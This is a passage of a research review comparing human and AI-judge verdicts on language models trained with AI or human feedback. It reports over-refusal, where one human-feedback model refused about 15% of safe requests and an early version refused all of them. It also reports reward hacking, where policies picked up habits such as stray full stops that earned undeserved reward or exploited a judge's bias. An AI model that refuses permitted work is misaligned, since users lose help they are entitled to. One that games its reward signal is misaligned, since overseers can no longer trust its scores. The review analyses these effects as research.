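Both kinds of training made the summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters for the baseline to 161 for the human-feedback policy and 164 for the AI-feedback policy. People may prefer a longer summary because it tells them more, or simply because it looks more thorough. Lee and colleagues therefore estimated what the win rates would have been if the summaries had been equally long.

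For each pair of models A and B, they fitted a curve that predicts the rater's choice from the ratio of the two lengths:

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(a + b \times \frac{\text{length of A's answer}}{\text{length of B's answer}}\right).$$

The fitted values of $a$ and $b$ are those that best match the recorded choices. The adjusted win rate is the curve's value at a length ratio of 1, $\sigma(a+b)$. The AI-feedback policy's summaries were on average 1.24 times as long as the baseline's. If the curve passes through 71% at a ratio of 1.24 and 59% at a ratio of 1, then making a summary 10% longer raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points.

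Adjusting for length lowers the AI-feedback policy's win rate over the baseline on summaries from 71% to 59%, and the human-feedback policy's from 73% to 61%. More than half of each policy's apparent gain was therefore associated with length. The adjustment makes little difference in helpful dialogue. In harmless dialogue it raises the harmless rates slightly, to 91% for AI feedback and 78% for human feedback.

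The length-adjusted figure of 59% may be too low, because the adjustment removes the value of useful detail along with that of padding. In the computer example, the AI-feedback summary was longer partly because it mentioned the shared family card, which a reader might want to know about. If some of the extra length was useful, the fair figure lies between 59% and 71%. Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect because it assumes that the curve captures how length affects preference, and they suggest training the policies to write answers of similar length instead.

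Using a plain length ratio causes another problem. Suppose two policies each write 100 characters on half the posts and 200 on the other half, but never the same length on the same post, and the longer summary wins 70% of the time. Each policy then wins half the comparisons. The length ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the fitted curve crosses 50% at their midpoint, 1.25. At equal length, a ratio of 1, it gives policy A a win rate of 43%, whichever policy is called A. This may be why the adjustment moved the direct comparison of summaries from 50% to 47%, although the two policies' average lengths differed by only three characters. Using the logarithm of the ratio would avoid the problem, because doubling and halving would then be equally far from equal length.

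The adjusted figures also vary between experiments. When Lee and colleagues tested whether combining human and AI labels helped, they again had people compare a human-feedback policy with the baseline. Its win rate was 74%, almost the same as before, but the adjusted figure was 67% instead of 61%. (Combining the labels did not help; the combined policy won 71% against the baseline and 48% against the human-feedback policy.) An uncertainty of several points in the adjustment has little effect on the conclusion that training helped, but it makes a difference of a few points between two kinds of label harder to detect.

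### How sensitive the comparison was

The even split is surprising because the AI labels matched people's preferences less well than the human labels did. Lee and colleagues tested the reward models on pairs that people had labelled and that neither model had been trained on. For summaries, the reward model trained on human labels picked the human choice 79.3% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%. The figures were 76.0% and 67.8% for helpful dialogue, and 72.1% and 69.7% for harmless dialogue. Some of the difference arises because the test labels came from the same collections as the human training labels, so a reward model trained on those could also learn habits peculiar to the annotators.

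In another experiment, people preferred the policy whose reward model was less accurate, even though accuracy was measured against human labels. One labelling prompt only asked which summary was better, while a more detailed prompt defined a good summary and asked for reasons. The detailed prompt's labels agreed with people slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%), but the reward model trained on them was less accurate (74.2% against 77.9%). People still preferred the summaries of the policy trained with the detailed prompt, by 59% to 41%.

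The even split may also have occurred because the comparison was insensitive to label quality. When the smallest PaLM 2 supplied the labels, they agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. The resulting policy beat the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% achieved with the largest PaLM 2, and after the length adjustment both win rates were 59%. If such poor labels reduced the win rate so little, the similar win rates of 71% for AI feedback and 73% for human feedback are weak evidence that AI labels are as good as human ones.

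Direct comparisons seem to be more sensitive than comparisons against the baseline, since raters distinguished between the policies trained with the two labelling prompts. The results of 50% and 52% between AI and human feedback therefore deserve more weight than the similar scores against the baseline. But an improvement of two points in label agreement led to a 59% win rate, while a fall of 15 points lowered the score against the baseline by only three points. Chance variation in training could partly explain these uneven effects. Lee and colleagues report one policy for each condition, so the variation between runs is unknown.

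The side experiments by Lee and colleagues help answer Sharma and colleagues' objection that AI feedback may improve a model only by passing on a stronger model's abilities. In the one on helpful dialogue, the same saved model was both the starting policy and the source of the reward for direct RLAIF, so no stronger model took part in the feedback. People preferred the trained policy to the baseline on 66% of prompts.

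### The missing automatic win rate

Both trained policies had learned to end summaries with stray full stops or spaces. Lee and colleagues suspect these endings earned undeserved reward, and they removed them with a program before the human evaluation. That makes sense for comparing the summaries' content, but it would hide relevant evidence in a study of the human-metric gap, because reward training can produce such habits and people and an AI judge might react to them differently. A study of the gap should have both people and the AI judge rate the original text, and then rate the cleaned text as a separate condition.

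The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences. After they corrected for length, neither kind of feedback meaningfully improved on the baseline. The paper mentions this in one sentence, without figures. The even split therefore comes from tasks on which training worked.

Lee and colleagues don't publish an automatic win rate for the trained policies, although they calculated one when choosing checkpoints. The agreement they report between AI and human labels is for pairs from the original datasets, not for answers the trained policies wrote. The study therefore supports rough parity between the two training methods on two tasks, and a lead for AI feedback in harmlessness, but it doesn't measure the gap between human and automatic judgments of the trained models.

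### Harmlessness labels at Anthropic

When Bai and colleagues introduced AI feedback in 2022, they had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose the better answer at each turn, which produced 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. The crowdworkers judged the AI-feedback models significantly more harmless than models trained entirely on human feedback, with little loss of helpfulness. When the labelling model reasoned step by step before choosing, the resulting policy was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

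The source of the labels was one of several differences between the models. People supplied the helpfulness labels for both, so the comparison concerns only the harmlessness labels. The human-feedback models started from a model trained only to predict text, while the AI-feedback models started from one that Bai and colleagues had also fine-tuned on revised answers. A model produced these answers by criticising and rewriting its own harmful replies.

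The raters' instructions changed between training and testing. Crowdworkers who labelled the human training data judged only which answer was more harmful or harmless, so the labels rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the final tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explains its objection over an evasive one when both are equally harmless. The human-feedback model was therefore tested against a standard that its training labels did not reflect. The researchers acknowledge this and suspect it explains why crowdworkers rated the model as less harmless towards the end of its training. They also recruited the test raters mainly through a different company.

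Over the same training, the automatic scores moved the other way. Bai and colleagues had trained a language model to predict harmfulness ratings, and its scores for the human-feedback model steadily improved. Its scores for the AI-feedback models also improved, and there the crowdworkers agreed that training had helped. The metric therefore overrated the model trained on human feedback, which is the opposite of the usual worry about AI feedback. The instructions probably explain this, because the ratings behind the automatic score measured success in provoking harmful text and did not penalise evasion. The automatic scores also came from 64 selected prompts, while the crowdworkers wrote their own. This comparison doesn't properly measure the gap between people and the metric, but it shows how changing the question put to raters can produce an apparent one.

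In Lee and colleagues' study, the human-feedback policy scored 12 points below the AI-feedback policy on harmlessness. Evasion can't explain this gap, even though the human labels came from Anthropic's earlier data, because the raters did not penalise evasion and an evasive policy should have scored well. The reason for the gap remains unclear.

Changing the written principles seems to affect people's judgments less than changing the kind of training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on a standard set of principles with one trained on principles gathered from the public, using 500 human comparisons for each pair of models. The standard model led by 22 Elo points in harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 53% of the time, and by 2 points in helpfulness. Both models learnt from AI feedback, so the result doesn't compare AI labels with human ones.

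### Safety rules at OpenAI

An OpenAI study comes closer to measuring the gap because it reports human and automatic results side by side. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained three models comparable in size to GPT-4, all of which learnt helpfulness from human preferences. One received no safety labels. Another also learnt from safety labels by annotators who had worked with similar instructions for months and rated answers from 1 to 7. The third received an additional reward, an early form of rubric reward, from a language model that judged whether simple statements about each answer were true, such as that it contained a short apology or criticised the user.

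Members of the research team then labelled the models' answers as refusals or compliance, without knowing which model had written them. The prompts included 283 requests that the models should answer and 70 that they should refuse.

| Model | Not unsafe, people | Not unsafe, automatic | Not over-refusing, people | Not over-refusing, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety labels | 93.6% | 87.0% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
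| Human safety feedback | 100.0% | 99.0% | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| AI safety feedback | 97.3% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% |

According to human raters, the human-feedback model never gave an unsafe answer but refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. The AI-feedback model refused 3% of those requests, and about 3% of its answers were unsafe. Which model is better depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than a needless refusal. On a combined score that weighs the two equally, the AI-feedback model scored 97.1 and the human-feedback model 91.7.

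The AI-feedback model's lead on the combined score shrank from 5.4 points to 3.3 in the automatic evaluation, even though that evaluation used the same kind of language-model verdicts that had supplied the reward. If the published standard errors are independent, the 2.1-point change has a standard error of about 2, so it could be chance. The automatic evaluation also used different prompts, and it seems that either the prompts were harder or the grader was stricter, because the share of unsafe answers roughly doubled both for the model without safety labels (from 6.4% to 13.0%) and for the AI-feedback model (from 2.7% to 6.1%). These figures give no sign that the grader favoured the model it had helped to train.

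That is reassuring only for a narrow kind of judgment, since people agree much more easily on whether an answer is a refusal than on whether it is good. Mu and colleagues had also tuned the grader's prompts on 518 answers that researchers labelled by hand, and the human evaluators were researchers on the team. The evaluators and the grader therefore shared one detailed standard, and ordinary users might have judged the answers differently.

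Annotators had supplied too few examples of poorly rated refusals, a fault that more careful collection could have reduced. As a result, the first model that Mu and colleagues trained on the human labels refused every safe request in the test. The researchers corrected the data before training the model in the table. As at Anthropic, the AI feedback had the advantage of following the evaluators' standard more exactly than the human labels did. That is a practical reason to use AI feedback, since a developer can change written rules and relabel the data in days, but it doesn't mean that a language model judges better than people who receive equally good instructions.

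### Specialist ratings of clinical notes

Specialists have rated at least one model trained with AI feedback, but the study did not separate the effect of AI feedback from that of human feedback. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 to write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. In a stage they call reinforcement learning from AI feedback, they treated the note written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro as preferred and their own model's note as rejected, and checked by hand that this was generally reasonable. No AI judge compared the notes, so this stage is closer to imitating Gemini than to training on an AI's verdicts. Three physicians then picked the best and worst of three notes for each prompt and corrected small errors in the best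 one, and the researchers trained the model on those choices.

Three other physicians rated notes for 40 conversations from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. In 90.4% of individual evaluations, they found the final model's notes acceptable or better for accuracy, completeness and readiness for use. On the assessment and treatment section, the model's readiness score was 4.2 against 4.1 for physician-written notes according to the abstract, but 4.1 against 4.0 according to the results section. Wang and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and a 0.1-point difference means little with three raters. Gemini's own notes scored highest on all three criteria.

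Nobody gave blinded ratings to the model between the two stages, so we can't tell from the scores what each kind of feedback contributed. During the Gemini stage, the model's word overlap with Gemini's notes, measured by ROUGE, rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for the patient's history and from 0.31 to 0.52 for the assessment. Yet when physicians read the model's notes at the start of the next stage, they most often complained of inaccurate or invented information. Two of the three saw a significant improvement after one round of training on their choices. These impressions were informal, but they fit what one would expect when a metric measures resemblance to the teacher model's notes and readers care about accuracy.

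### Comparisons with newer models

All these studies, and Guo and colleagues' study of online AI feedback, used models from 2024 or earlier. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published study in which people compare AI-feedback and human-feedback versions of a current model. The closest recent comparison is in the appendix of a paper on another subject, so such a study could have been missed in a similar place.

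*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a probe, a small trained classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to label pairs of answers. It also tests whether machine labels can replace the original ones, though its labels come from a probe rather than an AI judge's verdicts. Four annotators made 250 comparisons for each pair of models trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. With IPO, one method of direct preference training, people preferred the model trained on the probe's labels to the one trained on 50,000 original labels. With DPO, the most common such method, they preferred the model trained on the original labels. The winner therefore depended on the training method, whereas Lee and colleagues compared AI and human labels under only one method. An AI judge picked the same winner as people in all six comparisons,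 but that doesn't show that its win rates were close to theirs.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports human ratings of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but only against the model before training. In a small blinded test, the majority verdict of non-expert annotators favoured the trained policy on 50.7% of prompts and the original model on 8.7%, and the rest were ties. The majority verdict of four AI judges favoured the trained policy on 63.3% and the original on 13.3%, with 23.3% ties. The trained policy's win rate was therefore almost 13 points higher with the AI judges than with people. The difference falls to 4 points if a tie counts as half a win, and if ties are excluded, the win rate is 3 points higher with people. Most of the apparent gap therefore arises because people called ties more often, an option that raters in the Lee and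 colleagues study did not have.

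## Human and automatic verdicts on the same outputs

Few studies publish both human and automatic verdicts on the same trained models, and fewer do so for models trained on AI feedback. In the studies from 2023 and 2024, people and AI judges mostly agreed about which model was better. Recent studies report much larger gaps between human and automatic verdicts, but the largest comes from comparing models that differ in many ways besides the feedback they were trained on.

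### Comparisons from 2023 and 2024

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human rankings of training methods, where 1 means an identical order. The rankings were very close, since two swaps between neighbours in a list of eleven models are enough to lower a perfect correlation to 0.98. Some of the agreement came from models such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA 7B, which are so much better or worse than the rest that almost any rater would place them correctly. Among only the models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94.

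The result shows that in 2023 a cheap simulation could usually identify the better of two training methods. It can't show whether AI feedback widens the gap, because a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences and the two rankings cover differently trained models.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published human and automatic verdicts on the same policies in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. Like Lee and colleagues, they trained the smallest PaLM 2 to summarise Reddit posts. One policy learnt online, writing two new summaries at each step for the largest PaLM 2 to choose between. Another learnt from a fixed set of existing human-labelled pairs, as is usual in direct preference training. Only the online policy received labels on its own current summaries, so the comparison can't separate that advantage from the effect of using AI rather than human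 labels.

Gemini Pro, another Google model, preferred the online policy's summaries 82.1% of the time. Three human raters scored each summary from 1 to 5, and the online policy's average score was higher in 63.7% of comparisons, lower in 7.7% and tied in 28.6%. Gemini's verdicts come from probabilities, which are almost never exactly equal, so the size of the gap between Gemini and the human raters depends on how one counts the human ties.

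| Treatment of human ties | People's win rate for the online policy | Gemini's win rate minus people's |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted as wins | 64% | +18 points |
| Counted as half a win | 78% | +4 points |
| Left out | 89% | −7 points |

Gemini had to choose a winner, so the fairest comparison counts each human tie as half a win. The human percentages match 58 wins, 26 ties and 7 losses. If the sample was indeed 91 comparisons, the 78% human win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, and the 4-point gap from Gemini's figure could be chance. Gemini's figure may also be a little high because Guo and colleagues chose which saved versions to show people partly by their win rate with Gemini. On this task, people and Gemini agreed that the online policy was much better, and there is no clear evidence that they differed on how much better.

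A side experiment suggests that Gemini can rate a model trained on AI feedback less favourably than people do. Guo and colleagues repeated the online training with the smallest PaLM 2 as the labeller. Gemini preferred the resulting model to the one trained on fixed human labels only 36% of the time, while people rated the two almost equally, averaging 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. But Gemini and people agreed about the effect of length. When the researchers told the labeller to favour short or very short answers to requests for help, people's average rating fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26 respectively, still above the baseline's 3.19. Gemini's win rates against the baseline fell in the same order and also stayed above 50%.

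The same experiments indirectly compare ordinary RLAIF and RLHF. Guo and colleagues trained a policy with each method, following Lee and colleagues' recipe, and used Gemini to compare each policy with three online policies. The labellers for the online policies were the small, medium and large versions of PaLM 2.

| Opponent's labeller | Gemini's win rate for RLAIF | Gemini's win rate for RLHF | RLAIF's lead |
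|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 59% | 50% | 9 points |
| Medium | 48% | 36% | 11 points |
| Large | 18% | 13% | 5 points |

Gemini put the RLAIF policy ahead every time, but human raters did not. When they picked the best of four summaries, they chose the RLHF policy's 6% of the time and the RLAIF policy's 3%, with the rest going to the two direct-preference policies or ending in ties. In the study by Lee and colleagues, raters split evenly between the two kinds of policy. These results hint that Gemini gives AI feedback a lead of 5 to 11 points that human raters don't, which is roughly the quantity $D$ defined earlier. The evidence is weak because the 6% and 3% amount to a handful of summaries, the even split comes from another study's policies, and Guo and colleagues give no margin of error for Gemini's figures. PaLM 2 and Gemini also come from the same company, so a judge from elsewhere might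 not have favoured the RLAIF policy.

A similar hint appears in *RLCD* (2023), which compared RLAIF with a method called contrastive distillation. In contrastive distillation, a language model answers each request twice, once under a prompt that encourages a quality such as harmlessness and once under a prompt that discourages it. The method treats the first answer as preferred without having a model compare the two. In the RLAIF version, a language model scored the answers. People and GPT-4 then judged the trained models on harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlines.

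When a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model supplied the training data, both people and GPT-4 clearly rated contrastive distillation above RLAIF. When a 30-billion-parameter model supplied it, GPT-4 rated the two methods about equally and sometimes favoured RLAIF, while people always rated contrastive distillation at least as good. GPT-4 therefore rated the RLAIF policy more favourably than people did, but only where the two policies were nearly tied. A reversed ranking means least when the ratings are that close. Neither policy learnt from human labels, so the result can't show whether human feedback would have produced a smaller gap between human and GPT-4 ratings.

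### A near-unanimous judge and divided readers

The largest published gap between human and automatic verdicts is on short stories. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with non-reasoning models from the same companies. The researchers used 20 premises, mostly from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, to produce 60 pairs of stories. Twenty pairs compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and 40 compared OpenAI's GPT-5, at two settings for how long it reasons, with GPT-4o.

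Seven undergraduates in English and psychology read every pair without knowing which model had written which story. For each of five qualities, including empathy and narrative complexity, they chose the stronger story. They then chose the story they preferred overall. They could not declare a tie on any of these choices.

| Comparison | AI judge prefers the reasoning model | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | 95% interval for readers |
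|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic setting, against GPT-4o | 100.0% | 60.0% | 43.4–77.5% |
| GPT-5, high setting, against GPT-4o | 100.0% | 62.9% | 45.7–80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | 95.0% | 42.9% | 27.4–57.5% |
| All 60 pairs | 98.3% | 55.2% | |

The judge had passed a reasonable test beforehand. It combined open models from Meta and Alibaba, each scoring the qualities it had proved best at rating in trials, on a scale from 1 to 5. On most of an older set of 97 stories, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.644 with the average human rating, against about 0.51 for an earlier judge based on GPT-4o. The researchers call the figure optimistic because they chose the judge's components on the same stories. The older set also mixed stories by people with stories by models from 2023, many of them weak. A judge can do well on such a set by telling good stories from bad ones, so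 the result is weak evidence of how well it will choose between two competent ones.

The scoring method also inflated R1's win rate with the judge. The judge rated each story separately, and the researchers counted the story with the higher average as the winner. R1's stories scored only about 0.2 points higher than V3's on the 5-point scale, but they scored higher in almost every pair, so R1's win rate was 95%. Someone who saw only the average scores would probably have concluded that the judge rated R1 slightly higher, which is a much smaller disagreement with the readers.

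The readers barely agreed with one another. Pairs of readers preferred the same story in 51.9% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.070 across the questions. One reader chose the reasoning model's story 80% of the time, and another chose it 37% of the time.

Readers agreed so little that random error could explain more of the gap than one would expect. If every pair has a better story and readers err independently, 51.9% agreement implies an error rate of about 40%. If GPT-5's story was better in every pair, as the judge's verdicts imply, readers with that error rate would vote for it $0.40 + 1 \times 0.20 = 60\%$ of the time. The observed figures were 60.0% and 62.9%. Random error by readers would therefore produce a gap of about 40 points even if the judge were right about every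 GPT-5 pair.

For DeepSeek, the same calculation predicts 59%, but readers gave R1 only 42.9%. The prediction is just above the readers' interval, but it uses the error rate from all 60 pairs. If readers found the DeepSeek stories harder to tell apart than the others, the prediction would be closer to 50%, well within the interval. The change of sign is suggestive, but 20 pairs are too few to establish it.

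The researchers interpret the disagreement as taste instead of error, because readers spent minutes on each pair and most had one quality that closely tracked their overall preference. One reader might value clarity where another values emotional force. This is plausible for fiction, but readers who picked a favourite almost at random and filled in the other answers to match would also look consistent. The researchers also point to three pairs on which all seven readers agreed, though coin flips would produce about one such pair in 60. If the disagreement is mostly taste, the judge's error is to report a near-consensus that does not exist among readers, and more careful readers would not come closer to it.

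The study did not test AI feedback, and its design can't isolate the effect of that feedback. R1 and V3 started from the same base model, but R1's later training changed its objective, data and style together. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. The judge came from different model families than the models it judged, and most of its components predate reasoning models, so a preference for its own kind of writing is unlikely to explain the gap. A study of AI feedback could easily find a gap this large that the feedback did not cause.

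### Rewards that rose more than people's ratings

A reward model trained on human ratings can also overstate what people will notice. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained models to advise writers on their stories. They trained three reward models on 1,920 pieces of advice that people had rated, so the advice models' training signal was human feedback. One reward model scored whether the advice addressed the story's biggest problem (priority), one whether it was specific to the story, and one whether following it would improve the story (actionability).

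Five native English speakers with writing or editing experience then rated 150 pieces of advice from each of four models on a scale from 1 to 5. The next table compares their ratings with the reward models' scores for Google's Gemma 2 9B before and after training. The reward models' scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged here over the three story collections.

| Criterion | Reward before training | Reward after training | People before training | People after training |
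|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 0.67 | 0.87 | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| Specificity | 0.96 | 0.99 | 4.81 | 4.85 |
| Actionability | 0.76 | 0.86 | 3.70 | 3.96 |

The priority reward rose by a fifth of its scale, while people's priority ratings hardly moved. The actionability reward rose less, but people's ratings of actionability visibly improved. People's priority ratings still had room to rise, because another version of the model, trained on the actionability reward alone, reached 4.45. People rated that version better than the fully trained model at finding a story's main problem, although its priority reward was lower (0.83 against 0.87).

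Three AI judges that had no part in the reward did better than the average of the three rewards, which did not distinguish the actionability-only version from the fully trained one. The judges were larger models from the same families as the models in training, and they voted on which of two pieces of advice was more constructive. They ranked the actionability-only version higher in all three story collections. People also rated it more constructive, by 4.01 to 3.69.

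A reader would not have predicted this from the correlations that Stahl and colleagues publish. For overall constructiveness, human ratings correlated at 0.43 with the reward models' scores and at 0.38 with the AI judges' verdicts, while the scores and verdicts correlated with each other at 0.37. The reward looks like the slightly better metric, and the researchers cite these figures as a reason to train on it. But the correlations cover individual pieces of advice from all four models. A metric can correlate well with human ratings because it recognises obviously poor advice, yet be unable to compare two policies that have both learnt to score well on it. The 0.43 and 0.38 are also not quite comparable, since a reward model scores one text and a judge chooses between two.

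The human ratings are also noisy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31. Noise in individual ratings can weaken a correlation, but noise alone would not keep the average priority rating flat while actionability rose. The labels behind these rewards came from people, so the results also show that a training reward can diverge from human readers' judgments without AI feedback.

Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, reports a comparable failure with a reward that used no preference labels. The study tried to make a small Chinese model write less stiffly, without stock phrases of the "not only… but even more" kind. In one method, a speech synthesiser read the model's answers aloud, and answers were rewarded if their rhythm resembled that of human texts. Choosing answers this way brought the rhythm measurably closer. In blind comparisons, human raters picked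 the answer with the better rhythm score in 8 of 16 pairs, and an AI judge did so in 9 of 16. Sixteen pairs could reveal only a very strong preference, but neither the raters nor the judge showed any sign of noticing the difference in rhythm.

Qian then trained the small model on AI feedback. A language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared pairs of the small model's answers twice, with the order swapped, and Qian trained on the pairs where both verdicts agreed. Under the same judging procedure, the trained model won 18 of 24 comparisons with the original on new prompts, lost 2 and tied 4, for a win rate of 83%. Qian reports no human ratings of the trained model's answers, so the win rate comes entirely from the judge used in training. The 24 comparisons cover only eight prompts.

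Human readers would be useful here because the trained model wrote much less than it was asked to. The prompts asked for about 300 characters, and its typical answer had 151, down from 237 before training. The judge had chosen the shorter answer in 68% of the training pairs. Some readers might like the brevity, and others might object to getting half the length they asked for. Training on more of the judge's labels shortened the typical answer to 75 characters, and Qian rejected that version for its length alone. The first model still won 77% of the test pairs with answers of similar length, which suggests that the judge preferred it for more than brevity, but there were only 16 such pairs.

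Qian argues for relying on the judge because it proved more sensitive than a person. It identified the human-written text in all 16 pairs of a qualifying test, whereas the human rater's best score on similar material was 75%. The test shows that the judge can recognise human writing, but not that it would prefer the same answers as ordinary readers when a model wrote both. Qian lists that agreement as unconfirmed.

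### Decisions instead of preferences

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, measured people's success at a task instead of their preferences. Participants judged whether a Reddit post came from a person or an AI after reading a model's hints about what to look for, which were not allowed to state the answer. They did little better than chance (51.3%) with hints from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1.

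The researchers then trained Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters, in four ways. For the AI-feedback version, Qwen 3.6 itself picked the better of two sets of hints for each post, and the researchers used these choices for direct preference training. In the researchers' own method, a small program learnt from 21,263 human decisions to predict how people would respond to a set of hints, and the model received a higher reward when the program predicted a higher chance of a correct answer. The third version used the same method but replaced the human decisions with ones Qwen 3.6 made in the role of a participant. The fourth rewarded the model for classifying posts correctly itself.

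In the final experiment, 693 people made 7,455 decisions, each person seeing hints from only one version. After adjusting for the difficulty of the posts and the skill of the participants, the researchers estimated these accuracies:

| Source of the training signal | People's accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI preferences between hints | 51.0% | 47.5–54.5% |
| Simulated decisions | 55.1% | 50.9–59.2% |
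| Human decisions | 63.7% | 60.4–66.8% |

The contrast between simulated and human decisions is the most informative, because the rest of the procedure was the same. It is one of the few clean comparisons of machine and human labels on a current model, and the version trained with human labels scored almost 9 points higher on an objective measure. The lower score for AI preferences is harder to interpret. The researchers' method used the correct answers in its reward, while the AI-feedback version learnt only which hints Qwen 3.6 preferred. Some of the 13-point difference may come from that extra information rather than from the use of AI labels. The researchers also appear to have trained each version only once, so chance in training could account for part of either difference.

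Shu and colleagues found that the AI-feedback version was probably weak because of its labels. Even when an AI had written the post, Qwen 3.6 chose the hints that suggested a human author more than 83% of the time. Some of these hints, for example, drew attention to informal, emotional words. People who read hints from the resulting model correctly identified only 45.7% of the AI-written posts.

The experiment has no automatic win rate for the trained versions, so it cannot show how far human and automatic verdicts differ after training on AI feedback. A related comparison is possible using the hints from before training. With those hints, Qwen 3.6 playing the participant classified 76.4% of posts correctly, while people classified 51.3% correctly. A developer who tested the hints on the simulated participant would have greatly overestimated their usefulness. The researchers suspect that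 Qwen 3.6 can recognise AI text without help, in which case its score measures its own ability and is little evidence of how useful the hints are.

Nobody asked the participants which hints they liked, and they may have liked the unhelpful ones. Shu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people gave their lowest ratings to the decision aid that helped them most. A preference study and a decision study could therefore find gaps of opposite sign for the same model.

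### The results side by side

The last column of the table shows whether the automatic and human verdicts favour different models. For Guo and colleagues, human ties count as half a win.

| Study and comparison | Training signal | Automatic verdict | Human verdict | Does the sign differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues, rankings of training methods | AI feedback for the models judged automatically, human feedback for those judged by people | Rankings correlate at 0.94 among the trained methods | Same correlation | Can't tell, because the trained models differ |
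| Guo and colleagues, online policy against fixed human labels | AI feedback against human feedback | 82% for AI feedback | 78% for AI feedback | No |
| *RLCD*, larger data model | AI feedback against contrasting prompts | About equal, sometimes for AI feedback | Contrasting prompts equal or better | In some cases, near a tie |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, GPT-5 against GPT-4o | AI feedback not isolated | 100% for GPT-5 | 60–63% for GPT-5 | No |
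| The same study, R1 against V3 | AI feedback not isolated | 95% for R1 | 43% for R1 | Yes, but the human interval includes 50% |
| Stahl and colleagues, priority before and after training | Human feedback | Reward rises from 0.67 to 0.87 | Rating moves from 4.23 to 4.24 | No, but people saw almost no gain |
| The same study, priority in the full and actionability-only versions | Human feedback | Full version higher, 0.87 to 0.83 | Actionability-only version higher, 4.45 to 4.24 | Yes |
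| Qian, trained model against the original | AI feedback | 83% for the trained model | None | Unknown |
| Shu and colleagues, AI preferences against human decisions | AI feedback against human decisions | None | 51.0% against 63.7% correct decisions | Unknown |

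## Why training on AI feedback could widen the gap

In several of these studies, an automatic score rose during training while people's ratings rose less or stayed flat. One statistical reason is that training makes high-scoring answers more common, and an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the judge overrates it.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write an AI judge's score as a sum:

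$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is the part of the judge's error that would recur if the judge scored the same answer again, such as extra credit for a tidy list. Noise changes with every query. It can create a gap between win rates by itself, but training can't learn to exploit it because it doesn't depend on anything in the answer. Adding the same point to every score does no harm either, since training compares answers to the same prompt, so bias is harmful only when it differs between answers.

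The simplest way to optimise a score is to have a model write 16 answers to a prompt and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose there is no noise, and quality and bias vary independently between answers, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+1^2} = 1.41$. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected answer scores on average $1.77 \times 1.41 = 2.5$ units above the mean. Quality and bias contribute equally to the score, so 1.25 units of that gain are quality and the other 1.25 are bias.

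If the standard deviation of bias is half that of quality, the score's standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+0.25} = 1.12$ and the selected answer scores 2.0 units above average. Quality accounts for $1/1.25$, or 80%, of the score's variance, and therefore for 1.6 of the 2.0 units.

The same model also gives the selected answer's win rate against a 17th answer drawn at random from the same source as the other 16. The 17th answer has a one-in-17 chance of getting the judge's highest score, so the judge prefers the selected answer on 94% of prompts, however biased the judge is. The last column shows the win rate among readers who always recognise the better answer.

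| Standard deviation of bias | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Judge's win rate | Readers' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 94% | 91% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 94% | 83% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 94% | 72% |

Reinforcement learning changes the model instead of filtering its answers, but it favours the same ones. Suppose training maximises the average score minus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline. The best possible policy multiplies the baseline's probability of each answer by $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If quality and bias are normally distributed, average quality changes by

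$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Cov}(\text{quality},\,\text{bias})}{\lambda}.$$

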